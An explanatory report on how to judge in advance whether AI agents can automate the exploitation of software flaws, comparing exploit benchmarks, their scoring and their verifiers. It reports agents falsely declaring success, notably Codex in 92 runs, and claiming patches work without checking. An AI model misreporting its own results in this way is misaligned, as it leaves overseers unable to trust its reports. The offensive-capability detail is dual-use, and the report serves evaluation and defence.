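# Assessing in advance whether AI agents can automate the exploitation of software vulnerabilities

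## What has to be assessed, and before what

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker could use to breach the security of the computer running it. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes definitions from the US standards institute NIST under which a weakness counts even if nobody has ever used it.

Attackers appear to leave most vulnerabilities alone. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used a database that in early November 2026 held records of 418,263 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, each with its own CVE identifier. They had evidence of real attacks on 3,690 of these, fewer than one in a hundred. The true number is higher, since many attacks leave no public record, but defenders still cannot treat every flaw as an emergency. They have to choose which flaws to prioritize before an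 attack happens. Whether the attack can be automated weighs heavily in that choice, because a person can break into only a few servers a day by hand, while a program can break into thousands.

Public bodies label individual software flaws by whether attackers could automate their exploitation. Evaluators at AI companies, universities and government institutes now also assess AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use tools over many steps to reach a goal, such as breaking into a computer. They give an agent a flaw and see how far it gets towards a working attack. People describe both activities as assessing "automated exploitation", so it is easy to mistake a result of one for an answer to the other.

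### One flaw, from disclosure to attack

Suppose companies install a program called Inkwell on their own servers so that customers can upload documents through a web page. Inkwell and the dates that follow are invented.

On 2 March a security researcher notices that Inkwell mishandles a certain kind of document. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the software's maker does not know about it, so no fix exists. If a criminal found the same flaw last year, he may have been using it ever since. The researcher reports it privately, and she and the maker agree on a date to tell the public. This is called coordinated disclosure. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, such an announcement typically leaves out critical details to slow attackers down.

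The maker releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, on 20 March and announces the flaw a day later. The flaw now has a CVE identifier and has become a one-day vulnerability, one that the public knows about. Many writers call this an "n-day", since a one-day can be years old. The fix usually comes before the announcement. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructed 312 such histories and found that the fix came first in 268 of them, about 86%, and the disclosure in 19.

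A patch protects only the servers on which someone installs it, and it also helps attackers. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one, and that the changed lines tend to point to the flaw. So once the patch is public, Inkwell's customers need to install it before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw.

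On 24 March a stranger posts a document that makes Inkwell crash. The document is a proof of concept, which is an input or piece of code showing that a flaw exists. The crash is a nuisance, but it doesn't give the stranger control of the server or access to the documents on it. For that he needs an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to breach security, for example by running his own commands on the server. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". Turning a triggering input into a breach takes close reasoning about how the program behaves while it runs, and usually a way past several layers of defence. The paper adds that this work has remained hard for human specialists despite decades of research.

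People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, the category "public PoC" includes material from Metasploit, a well-known toolkit that contains working exploits. Many posted proofs of concept, however, do nothing at all. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-functional proofs of concept appeared online after two flaws in the PHP programming language were patched in October 2026. Google called them part of a flood of exploits written by language models "that are claimed to work but don't". Security staff had to check each one. An assessor who treats a posted proof of concept as a sign of imminent attack will therefore raise some false alarms. Counting the post itself as an attack is a mistake, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy never count a proof of concept as exploitation in their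 timelines.

By 2 April somebody has a working exploit for Inkwell. On 9 April the attacks begin, against every unpatched server the attacker can find.

### The four steps of an attack

Having an exploit is one part of an attack. Security analysts commonly describe the whole as a "kill chain", a term from US military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it to computer intrusions, drawing on what their employer, Lockheed Martin, had observed between 2004 and 2010. Their chain has seven steps. The first four take an attacker as far as the break-in:

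1. Reconnaissance is finding targets. For Inkwell, the attacker works out which companies run the program.
2. Weaponization is preparing the attack, by joining the exploit to whatever the attacker wants to run on the victim's machine.
3. Delivery is getting the prepared attack to the target, here through the page where customers send in documents.
4. Exploitation is making it work: the flaw gives way and the attacker's code runs.

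The remaining three steps are installing a lasting foothold, controlling it from outside, and doing whatever the intruder came to do. Hutchins and colleagues place the human operator in these later steps, with "hands on the keyboard" once the outside connection is up. An attack can therefore be automated through the first four steps and carried out by hand afterwards.

They called the sequence a chain because a failure at any step stops the attacker. Similarly, one manual step can limit how much automation speeds up the whole attack. If a person has to telephone each company to learn whether it uses Inkwell, the campaign can go no faster than those calls, even if a machine does everything else.

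This vocabulary is slightly odd for assessing automation, because Hutchins and colleagues developed it to describe patient, manually operated espionage. They introduced worms and viruses as an older, "automated risk" that anti-virus technology had already much reduced. CERT/CC later used the first four steps of their chain to measure automation.

### Two questions that share a word

Whether a given AI system can produce and run exploits without human help depends on the model, the tools around it, the time it gets and the safeguards its developer has switched on, and the answer can change with the next model. Evaluators often describe this ability as "end-to-end", meaning that the agent covered every step from a stated starting point to a verified attack with no human help. An agent in ExploitGym normally starts with an input that already triggers the flaw and finishes by running unauthorized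 code on a target that the testers provide. Another test might start with only a paragraph of public description. Both could accurately be called "end-to-end", so the label means little unless the evaluators say where their test starts and stops.

Whether attackers can automate the exploitation of a given vulnerability is a question about the flaw. CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* treats it as a yes-or-no judgement of whether attackers can reliably automate the four steps. This judgement is part of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), CERT/CC's method for ranking vulnerabilities. The definition contains nothing about AI and covers any attacker and any kind of automation, even a short script. The answer depends on how people deploy the software and whether common defences interfere.

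Inkwell shows that whether a flaw is automatable and whether an AI agent can write the exploit are separate questions. If companies leave Inkwell's web page open to the internet, a script may be able to find the servers and run the exploit against them. The flaw would then be automatable even if no AI model could write that exploit. If companies run Inkwell only on closed office networks, an agent might write a flawless exploit from the patch in an hour, but an attacker would still have no automatic way to find or reach the servers.

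The two answers also differ in scope. An evaluator reports how often an agent succeeds across a collection of flaws, while the label concerns a single flaw. A company running Inkwell cannot tell from an average success rate how exposed it is.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has described something close to this distinction in real intrusions. Its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, says that AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change the vulnerabilities they target. CISA based this on incidents it had observed and responded to, so the alert is good evidence about the tools attackers had in 2026 but weak evidence about better ones.

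### Writing an exploit and running one

"Automated" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a machine writes an exploit, or that it runs a finished exploit against one target after another, which computers did long before AI agents existed.

The clearest case is Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its timeline. The flaw, in Microsoft database software, was disclosed in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the announcement. The worm began to spread about six months later, on 25 January 2003. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. No person picked the targets or approached them one at a time, but a person had written the exploit. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues)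 notes that the worm contained code borrowed from an exploit that had already been published. In today's terms, Slammer exploited a one-day vulnerability that was about as automatable as a vulnerability can be, and no AI was involved.

*Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) traces research on writing exploits automatically to the early 2000s. Brumley and colleagues showed in 2008 that hints from a patch could help generate an exploit, and Avgerinos and colleagues later built what the paper regards as the first end-to-end method. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then sponsored the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between systems that found flaws, generated exploits and patched software automatically. *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (Brooks, 2017) describes two of the winning systems, which relied on program analysis and used no language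 models.

Each of these methods worked only on particular programs or types of flaw and required considerable expertise. In May 2025, *Good News for Script Kiddies?* reported that there was still no general, easy-to-use technique. Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier work for often assuming a certain class of flaw or switching off some defences. Since the idea that a machine can write an exploit is not new, evaluators want to learn how widely AI agents can do it and with how little help.

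An exploit written by an AI agent does not necessarily spread between computers. In some ExploitGym tasks, the agent starts with limited access to a computer and tries to gain more by exploiting the core of the Linux operating system. Such an exploit may be hard to write and very useful to an intruder who is already inside, but it does not by itself give access to a second computer.

According to Help Net Security, Google reported in November 2026 that its threat analysts had found an exposed server with software that drafted exploits from newly released patches and then launched them. The analysts said this was the first time they had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop. A comment in the operator's files labelled the system a pilot. The case shows that systems combining the two exist outside the laboratory, but an assessor needs to know how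 often they work and for which flaws, which one case cannot show.

### Before release, or before the attack

For an AI system, "in advance" means before the developer releases it. Evaluators can run the system as often as their resources allow, but they cannot test it on all the flaws it will encounter, because many of next year's vulnerabilities have not been discovered yet. They therefore have to generalise from old flaws to new ones. The developer can, however, delay the release until the tests are done.

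For a vulnerability, "in advance" means before anyone attacks it. The analyst knows the flaw but has to guess at the attackers, and does not control the timing. For Inkwell, the useful period for an assessment ran from 21 March to 9 April, but nobody could have known on 21 March that it would last nineteen days.

Even afterwards, often nobody knows when exploitation began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy looked for the earliest dated evidence of exploitation for each of 3,756 vulnerabilities. For 2,401 of them, the best available date was the day the vulnerability was added to a catalogue of exploited flaws. Somebody had seen the attack before then, sometimes years before. They warn that a lack of evidence does not show that no exploitation occurred. An analyst may therefore wrongly believe that a label comes before the first attack.

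Public bodies can only label flaws they have heard of, so they cannot label a zero-day before attackers start using it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. Tests of AI systems are less restricted because they measure an ability, which may carry over to flaws that no one has reported yet.

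### Who needs the answer

AI developers need to know what a model can do before they decide who gets access to it and with which safeguards. Wang and colleagues call this knowledge essential for responsible deployment. They also point out that defenders use exploitation to judge how severe a flaw is and to check that a fix works, so a developer who blocks the ability also denies it to defenders. AI security institutes, such as the United Kingdom's, need the same information on behalf of governments, which would otherwise have to rely on a company's account of its own product.

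Different people use the assessment of a vulnerability. CERT/CC distinguishes between suppliers, who write the patch, deployers, who install it, and coordinators, who decide whether a reported flaw needs their help. At Inkwell, the deployer is an administrator with a long queue of updates and limited hours in which the servers can be out of service. If attackers can automate the exploitation of a flaw, even a company too small to interest a human intruder is a likely victim, so the administrator should move the update up the queue.

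Regulators need this assessment because they set the patching deadlines. CISA (2026) made exploit automation one of four factors in Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (BOD 26-04), its June order on how quickly US federal agencies must patch, and warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the agency wanted to free up time for the most urgent flaws and leave lower-risk ones to regular patch cycles (Federal News Network). The directive's effect extends beyond the agencies. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, said six days later that it would make its own matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

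## Testing an agent that starts from a public description

On 21 March, an attacker who wants to break into Inkwell has little more than the maker's announcement and the patch. Evaluators can put an AI agent in roughly the same position by giving it the public description of an older flaw and a copy of the vulnerable software.

Evaluators usually collect many such tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set with a common scoring rule. The designer must decide what the agent knows at the start, which software it faces, what counts as success, who or what verifies it, how much time and money the agent gets, and whether to switch off the model's refusals. Most of these choices can double or halve a score even when the model stays the same.

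### From 13% to 45% on one benchmark

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang, 2024) reported an early test of this kind and found that agents could exploit known flaws autonomously when given descriptions of them. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), whose team included three of those four researchers, pointed out that this study and a related one on zero-days covered only 25 vulnerabilities between them, and that each task allowed for a single type of attack. With 25 tasks, one lucky success adds four percentage points to the success rate.

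A small sample of flaws is also more likely to be unusually easy to exploit. In a talk on *CVE-Bench*, Kang said the zero-day success rate was about 10% on the new benchmark, compared with 60% in an earlier result from his laboratory. He took the gap as a sign that the choice of vulnerabilities can greatly change a score.

CVE-Bench contains 40 vulnerabilities in free, open-source web applications, all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. Each is rated "critical", meaning it scores at least 9.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a measure of technical severity. For each one, Zhu and colleagues set up a working copy of the vulnerable application and reproduced an exploit, so they know that every task has a solution. This work typically took 5 to 24 hours per vulnerability.

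The agent gets the application's web address and a list of eight goals, and succeeds if it achieves any one of them. The goals are to make the site stop responding, read files on the server, create a file there, read the database, change the database, log in as administrator, raise an ordinary user's privileges, or make the server contact a forbidden address. The one-day prompt also includes the flaw's description from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. The zero-day prompt omits this description, so the agent has to find the flaw itself. The zero-day setting is simulated, because all 40 flaws were already public when the tests took place.

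The first results were low. An agent designed for hacking-competition puzzles exploited 2.5% of the flaws, and teams of agents with specialist security tools exploited 13%. Both had the description and five attempts, and both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

Later agents have scored higher. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models on version 2.1 of the benchmark in May 2026. The best of them, Kimi-K2.5, exploited 26.1% of the flaws in a single attempt under the one-day prompt and 18.3% under the zero-day prompt. The paper's system, also called CyberEvolver, rewrites an agent's instructions and tools after each failure. It raised these figures to 45.0% and 37.5%.

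The 13% and 45% results are a little over a year apart. Fan and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, different agents and up to sixteen attempts at each flaw, so the rise does not measure progress in models alone. They also did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the strongest of those may well score higher.

### What the agent knows at the start

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym*, measured the effect of information directly. Their benchmark contains 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers a given flaw. They ran the same agent, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with four different amounts of information:

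- With only the program's source code, it reproduced 3.5% of the flaws.
- With a text description as well, usually a couple of dozen words long, it reproduced 9.4%.
- With a record of where the program crashes, it reproduced 13.1%.
- With the patch and the patched source code on top of all that, it reproduced 17.1%.

The score rose almost fivefold with the same model and the same flaws. The description alone nearly tripled it.

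The last condition resembles Inkwell's situation once the patch is out, except that the agent also gets a crash record. That record comes from an input that already triggers the flaw, and an attacker on 21 March is still trying to create such an input. Because the record also points to the faulty code, these results do not show how much the patch alone would have helped.

Varying the information an agent receives can also show why it fails. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AgentXploit-Bench, which contains 72 flaws from 12 open-source projects. The projects are software for building or running AI agents, so one AI system attacks another. An agent that starts from source code and fails to produce a working attack may have missed the flaw, or found it and been unable to exploit it. AgentXploit-Bench has three modes to distinguish these cases.

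In analysis-only mode, the agent reads the source code and reports how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, without attacking anything. In exploit-only mode, the testers describe the flaw, the dangerous operation and the objective, and the agent has to build the attack. In end-to-end mode, the agent gets the source code and a running target but no description of the flaw, and has to do both the analysis and the attack.

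Liang and colleagues' own system recovered the right path 71.8% of the time in analysis-only mode and succeeded 88.0% of the time in exploit-only mode. End to end, it succeeded 59.3% of the time, close to the roughly 63% (71.8% of 88.0%) expected if the two steps failed independently. So the system lost more attacks by overlooking the flaw than by failing to exploit it. In 20 of the 29 failures in the first end-to-end run, it never reported the right path, and in the other nine it reported the path but could not complete the attack.

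This matters for one-day vulnerabilities because a public announcement reveals part of what an attacker would otherwise have to find. But the exploit-only description is more precise than many announcements, so an agent that started from an ordinary announcement and the source code would probably score between 59% and 88% on these flaws.

### Which software the agent faces

All of these benchmarks use open-source software, and their designers drop flaws that they cannot reproduce. Zhu and colleagues also excluded flaws specific to one platform, such as Windows. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would exploit commercial products whose source code is secret.

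Even within open-source web software, an agent's success depends heavily on the type of flaw. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest comparison of agents. It first screened 20 agents on three vulnerabilities and rated each on 16 features, from running scripts to handling errors. Three agents did well enough to continue: OpenHands and SWE-agent, which are software engineering agents, and CAI, which is a security agent. The screening was rough, because it used only three vulnerabilities and some of the features, such as ease of installation, have little to do with exploiting software.

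Liu and colleagues then tested the three agents on 80 web vulnerabilities, each with three different models. Starting from the source code and the public description, the agent had to set up a running copy of the application, find the flaw, write an exploit and show that it worked. The best combination, OpenHands with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.5% of the vulnerabilities within three tries.

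That average covers very different results for different classes of flaw. The same combination reproduced 63% of the flaws in a class that affects JavaScript libraries, which are collections of reusable code, but none of the SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker interfere with an application's database. SQL injection is one of the oldest and best-documented classes of flaw, so a lack of published knowledge is very unlikely to explain the failure.

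Much of the difficulty was in setting up the software. The best combination got a working copy running for 29% of all the vulnerabilities but only 8% of the SQL injection flaws, which tend to need a database and several other services. An attacker's target is already running, and although he may want a copy to practise on, he can sometimes manage without one. Liu and colleagues' end-to-end score therefore partly measures skill at system administration, and it probably understates what the same agents could do against a live server.

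The other obstacle was logging in. Many of the applications required an account, and Liu and colleagues did not let the agents use a web browser. In a separate experiment on 12 SQL injection flaws, they varied how much help the agents got with logging in. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of the flaws when given a login token (a code that proves the user has already signed in), 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% when it had no login information. Averaged over all nine combinations of agent and model, the rates were 50%, 28% and 3%. Without this experiment, a reader might have concluded that the agents could not trigger SQL injection flaws.

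One project can also skew a benchmark's results. GPT_Academic accounts for 22 of the 72 flaws in AgentXploit-Bench. In the first run, Liang and colleagues' system exploited 19 of those 22 but only 24 of the other 50. In CyberGym, success varied with the length of the input needed to trigger a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55.3% of the flaws whose known input was shorter than 10 bytes, and under 15% of those that needed 100 bytes or more.

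Test designers have to use old flaws, which a model may have read about during training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on CyberGym flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended. Three of the four models did about equally well on both groups. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The check is reassuring but weak, because GPT-4.1 reproduced only eight of 142 later flaws, and a moderate effect of memory could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

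### What counts as success

CVE-Bench's rule is lenient in giving the same credit for making a website stop responding as for logging in as its administrator. The stranger's document from 24 March would count as a success if it took Inkwell's website down. An assessor who wants to know whether an agent can take control of servers would need separate results for each of the eight goals.

In CyberGym, the agent only has to crash the program, but the rule for success is stricter. The testers run the agent's input on the program before and after the patch. The input has to crash the old version but not the patched one, which shows that it triggers the intended flaw and not another. To make the crashes reliable, the testers build the program with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop it when it misuses memory. The same input might have no visible effect on an ordinary copy of the program.

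An agent that succeeds in CyberGym has therefore produced a proof of concept. It has not run its own commands on the target, got past the defences of a normal installation or reached someone else's server. CyberGym tests none of the work that Inkwell's attackers did between 24 March and 2 April to turn a crash into an exploit.

The strict rule also counts any input that crashes the patched version as a failure, which leaves out some results that an attacker would value. Agents produced 759 such inputs during the tests, either because they had missed the intended flaw or because the patch was incomplete. From these inputs, Wang and colleagues identified nine previously unreported vulnerabilities.

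*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to CyberGym. "E2E" stands for end-to-end, which refers to the life cycle of a vulnerability from discovery to repair. The benchmark contains 920 flaws from 139 projects. The agent gets the source code and the tools to build the program, but no description of the flaw. It has to find a flaw, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a patch that stops the crash without breaking anything else. These steps make up a complete job for a defender, but an attacker who finished them would have only a crash and a patch, and would not have broken into anything.

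OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced a crash in 67.9% of the tasks and completed the whole sequence in 65.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 37.9%. These figures count any flaw that the agent finds and fixes. When Shi and colleagues also required the patch to stop the crash from the original flaw, GPT-5.4's score fell from 65.9% to 22.2%. The higher score better indicates whether an agent can find any flaw in a program, and the lower one whether it can find a particular flaw, but neither measures whether it can write an exploit.

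In Liu and colleagues' tests, the exploit code from OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 ran without errors for 70.0% of the vulnerabilities but triggered the flaw for only 21.3%. If "working" had meant only that the code ran, the score would have been more than three times as high.

An attack that achieves a real breach in a test may still fail elsewhere. Liang and colleagues checked seven of their successful attacks against ten rules from a widely used web firewall, and four set off at least one rule. Seven attacks are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but the result is a reason not to read a benchmark score as a success rate against defended servers.

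### Who or what verifies it

Agents' reports of their own success are unreliable. Liang and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 216 times on AgentXploit-Bench under its default settings. It achieved a verified breach in 83 runs. In another 92, it declared the job complete when it had not succeeded. A tester who relied on the agent's reports would have recorded a success rate of about 81% instead of the true 38.4%. Shi and colleagues likewise found agents claiming that their patches worked without checking them.

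Designers therefore prefer a program that inspects the target after the attack. In AgentXploit-Bench, this verifier runs outside the agent and can read parts of the target that the agent is not allowed to. The agent must also have reported the flaw it exploits, so it cannot get credit for describing a hard flaw and attacking an easy one. However, the verifier checks for only one outcome per task, so the eight further vulnerabilities that Liang and colleagues' system found in the same projects did not count towards its score.

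Writing a verifier for web applications takes a lot of work because the evidence of success differs between applications. In the same talk on *CVE-Bench*, Kang gave the example of a database log that contains a command the database never ran. A grader that only searched the log would wrongly record a success. The CVE-Bench team therefore wrote a separate grader for each application. Automatic graders also make mistakes, and the section on how test scores mislead covers an audit of CVE-Bench's grading.

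Liu and colleagues had people confirm each result. This avoids some errors of automatic grading, but it takes time, and other researchers cannot repeat the judgement as easily as they can rerun a program.

### How much time and money the agent gets

Shi and colleagues limited each CyberGym-E2E run to 90 minutes and $10 in model fees, then tried other limits. Of the benchmark's original 615 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.4% with a budget of $1, 11.0% with $5, 19.2% with $10 and 34.1% with no limit on cost.

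A uniform budget favours models that cost less per word processed. Under the $10 limit, the newer Opus 4.6 scored 37.9%, far behind GPT-5.4 at 65.9%. Without the limit, Opus 4.6 reached 62.6%. An assessor who saw only the scores under the limit might have thought Opus 4.6 a much weaker system, when much of the difference was due to price. An attacker who expects to make thousands of dollars from an intrusion has no reason to stop spending at $10, so a score under a tight budget is best read as a minimum when judging risk.

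A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. Of the 92 AgentXploit-Bench runs in which Codex wrongly declared itself finished, 88 had budget left. When Liang and colleagues allowed it four times as much text and told it to continue until it succeeded or used up the budget, its success rate rose from 38.4% to 45.8%.

The number of attempts is also part of an agent's budget. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 10.0% of the vulnerabilities tested by Liu and colleagues on the first try and 22.5% within three. But when Fan and colleagues gave an unchanged agent on Kimi-K2.5 sixteen attempts at each vulnerability with CVE-Bench's zero-day prompt, its score rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%. CyberEvolver, which revised the agent after each failure, reached 37.5% with the same limit of sixteen attempts. A score "within sixteen attempts" therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can learn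 from earlier attempts.

Failed attempts also matter less in a laboratory test, where each costs a few dollars, than in an attack on a company's server, where one may alert the people who run it.

### Whether the model's refusals are on

Developers train their models to refuse many requests to attack computers. The benchmark records a refusal as a failure, so the score does not distinguish a model that refused a task from one that tried and could not do it. Testers should leave the refusals on if they want to know what ordinary customers could do with the model, and switch them off if they want to know what the model is capable of, perhaps because someone might steal it or get round its safeguards.

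Developers can test their own models with a form of access that standard users don't have, so their results may not apply to the standard version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* presents strong exploit-writing results for its 2026 model Astra, but adds that they "reflect capabilities with Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue is a separate form of access. Outside researchers often have only the standard version, and their scores for the same model could be lower for that reason alone.

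Caution short of an outright refusal can have the same effect. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 2.5% on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues found that the model often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and the run ended because no user was there to answer. They did not see this in the other models. A single instruction to carry on might have raised the score, so the 2.5% is weak evidence that o4-mini lacked the skill.

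### What the tests leave out

None of these benchmarks tests reconnaissance, because either the testers give the agent a target or the agent builds its own copy. They also don't require the agent to repeat a successful attack on a second server that is configured differently.

The table compares each test with the four steps up to the break-in. Where a test covers a step, it does so only against a single laboratory target.

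| Test | What the testers supply | What the agent must achieve | Kill chain steps left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, one-day | Address of a running web application, eight goals, description of the flaw | Any one of the eight goals | Reconnaissance |
| CVE-Bench, zero-day | The same, without the description | Any one of the eight goals | Reconnaissance |
| AgentXploit-Bench, analysis-only | Source code | A correct account of how an attack could work | All four |
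| AgentXploit-Bench, exploit-only | Description of the flaw, objective, running target | A verified breach | Reconnaissance |
| AgentXploit-Bench, end-to-end | Source code, running target | A correct account of the flaw and a verified breach | Reconnaissance |
| CyberGym, main task | Source code, description of the flaw, vulnerable program | A crash that the patch prevents | All four; the crash is at most a start on weaponization |
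| CyberGym-E2E | Source code, tools to build the program | A crash and a working patch | All four; the crash is at most a start on weaponization |
| Liu and colleagues, end-to-end | Source code, description of the flaw | An exploit that works on the agent's own copy | Reconnaissance, and delivery to anyone else's server |

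## Testing an agent that starts from a known bug

CyberGym ends once the agent has crashed the program. Two benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, measure how well AI agents do the work that follows.

### From a crash to control

A crash often means that an input made a program misuse its memory and something then stopped the program. An attacker needs the program to keep running and do what he wants. He has to turn the misuse into a small but reliable form of control, then build on it until he can run his own commands. Some flaws do not allow this.

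An agent can be good at triggering flaws but poor at exploiting them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. The model triggered 27 of them, but in the standard set-up it could not use any of them to run its own code.

Anthropic's models show a similar split between finding flaws and exploiting them. SecurityWeek reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable system, at finding flaws but was well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, and it attributes the skill Opus 5 does have to general improvement. This suggests that exploit writing depends partly, but not entirely, on specific training.

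### What ExploitGym supplies and checks

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, each built around one real flaw that the software's maker has since patched. The Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, accounts for 193 tasks, and V8 accounts for 185. The other 520 concern userspace programs, which are ordinary programs, such as video converters, that run outside the kernel.

For each task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggers it. Wang and colleagues withhold the patch by default. The agent can practise on its own copy but must attack a separate target, which it can reset as often as it likes. The target holds a newly generated secret that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have, so submitting the correct secret proves a breach.

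An agent given a known flaw may exploit a different one, because old software tends to contain other flaws and some may be easier to exploit. A second AI agent therefore reads the full record of the run and judges whether the exploit relied on the intended flaw. The attempt counts as a success only if it did.

Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that was never generally released, captured the secret in 226 tasks, but the judge accepted only 157. GPT-5.5 captured it in 210, and the judge accepted 120. In most of the rejected runs that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Occasionally it decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and looked for a new one.

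Which count to use depends on the question. Inkwell's administrator wants to know how dangerous one particular flaw is, so the judged count is the right one. Someone deciding whether to release the model should also look at the larger count, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

The judge is fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of it with human experts on 58 runs. The one based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times it disagreed, it had wrongly accepted an exploit of an unrelated flaw. For most models, both judges scored each run and people settled the disagreements, but only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview runs. At the error rate in the audit, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, though two mistakes are too few for a good estimate.

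OpenAI had the same problem outside a benchmark. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), its agents claimed 200 successful exploits in an early run against the Linux kernel. Human reviewers found that 20 of the exploits used a different flaw from the one assigned, and OpenAI then added an independent check.

### Results by kind of software

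In the main experiment, each agent had two hours and one attempt per task. The standard defences were off, and each model ran inside its recommended coding agent. The model developers also switched off their safety filters for the tests. With OpenAI's normal filters on and the default instructions, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of cases.

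Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with the defences on. The table gives the number of successes for the two strongest models, with the share of all tasks in brackets.

| Software | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Userspace programs | 520 | 107 (20.6%) | 25 (4.8%) | 71 (13.7%) | 10 (1.9%) |
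| V8 | 185 | 38 (20.5%) | 17 (9.2%) | 27 (14.6%) | 3 (1.6%) |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6.2%) | 3 (1.6%) | 22 (11.4%) | 8 (4.1%) |
| All | 898 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) |

The other models were far behind. With the defences off, GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks and no other model solved more than 15.

Mythos Preview led overall, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks. Wang and colleagues treat kernel exploits as an especially important sign of advanced ability. Many kernel flaws depend on timing that an attacker cannot fully control, small differences between versions can break an exploit, and a kernel crash gives little information about what went wrong. An assessor concerned mainly with intruders gaining full control of Linux machines would have ranked GPT-5.5 first.

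The percentages probably understate what the agents could do. Nobody knows how many of the 898 flaws are exploitable, because most of the tasks have no known solution. Across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs, the agents together solved 239 tasks. Mythos Preview solved about two-thirds of those within two hours.

More time would also have helped Mythos Preview. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, it kept adding successes well after the second hour. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 successes, so a longer limit widens the gap between the two models.

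Some models also stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Opus 4.7 often concluded that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Its low score is partly due to stopping early, which different instructions might reduce.

### What the standard defences stop

ExploitGym includes defences that ordinary systems use. Some randomise the layout of memory so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Another detects tampering before it can take effect. V8's sandbox is meant to confine damage to the memory that a web page's own programs use. A kernel setting limits how much of the system an unprivileged program can reach.

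Together they stopped most of the attacks. Mythos Preview kept 45 of its 157 successes, or 29%, and GPT-5.5 kept 21 of 120, or 18%. GPT-5.4 kept three of 54, and the weaker models lost all of theirs. In one of the successes it lost, GPT-5.4 had started from an input that crashed only a developers' test version of V8 and had still managed to run its own code on the release version.

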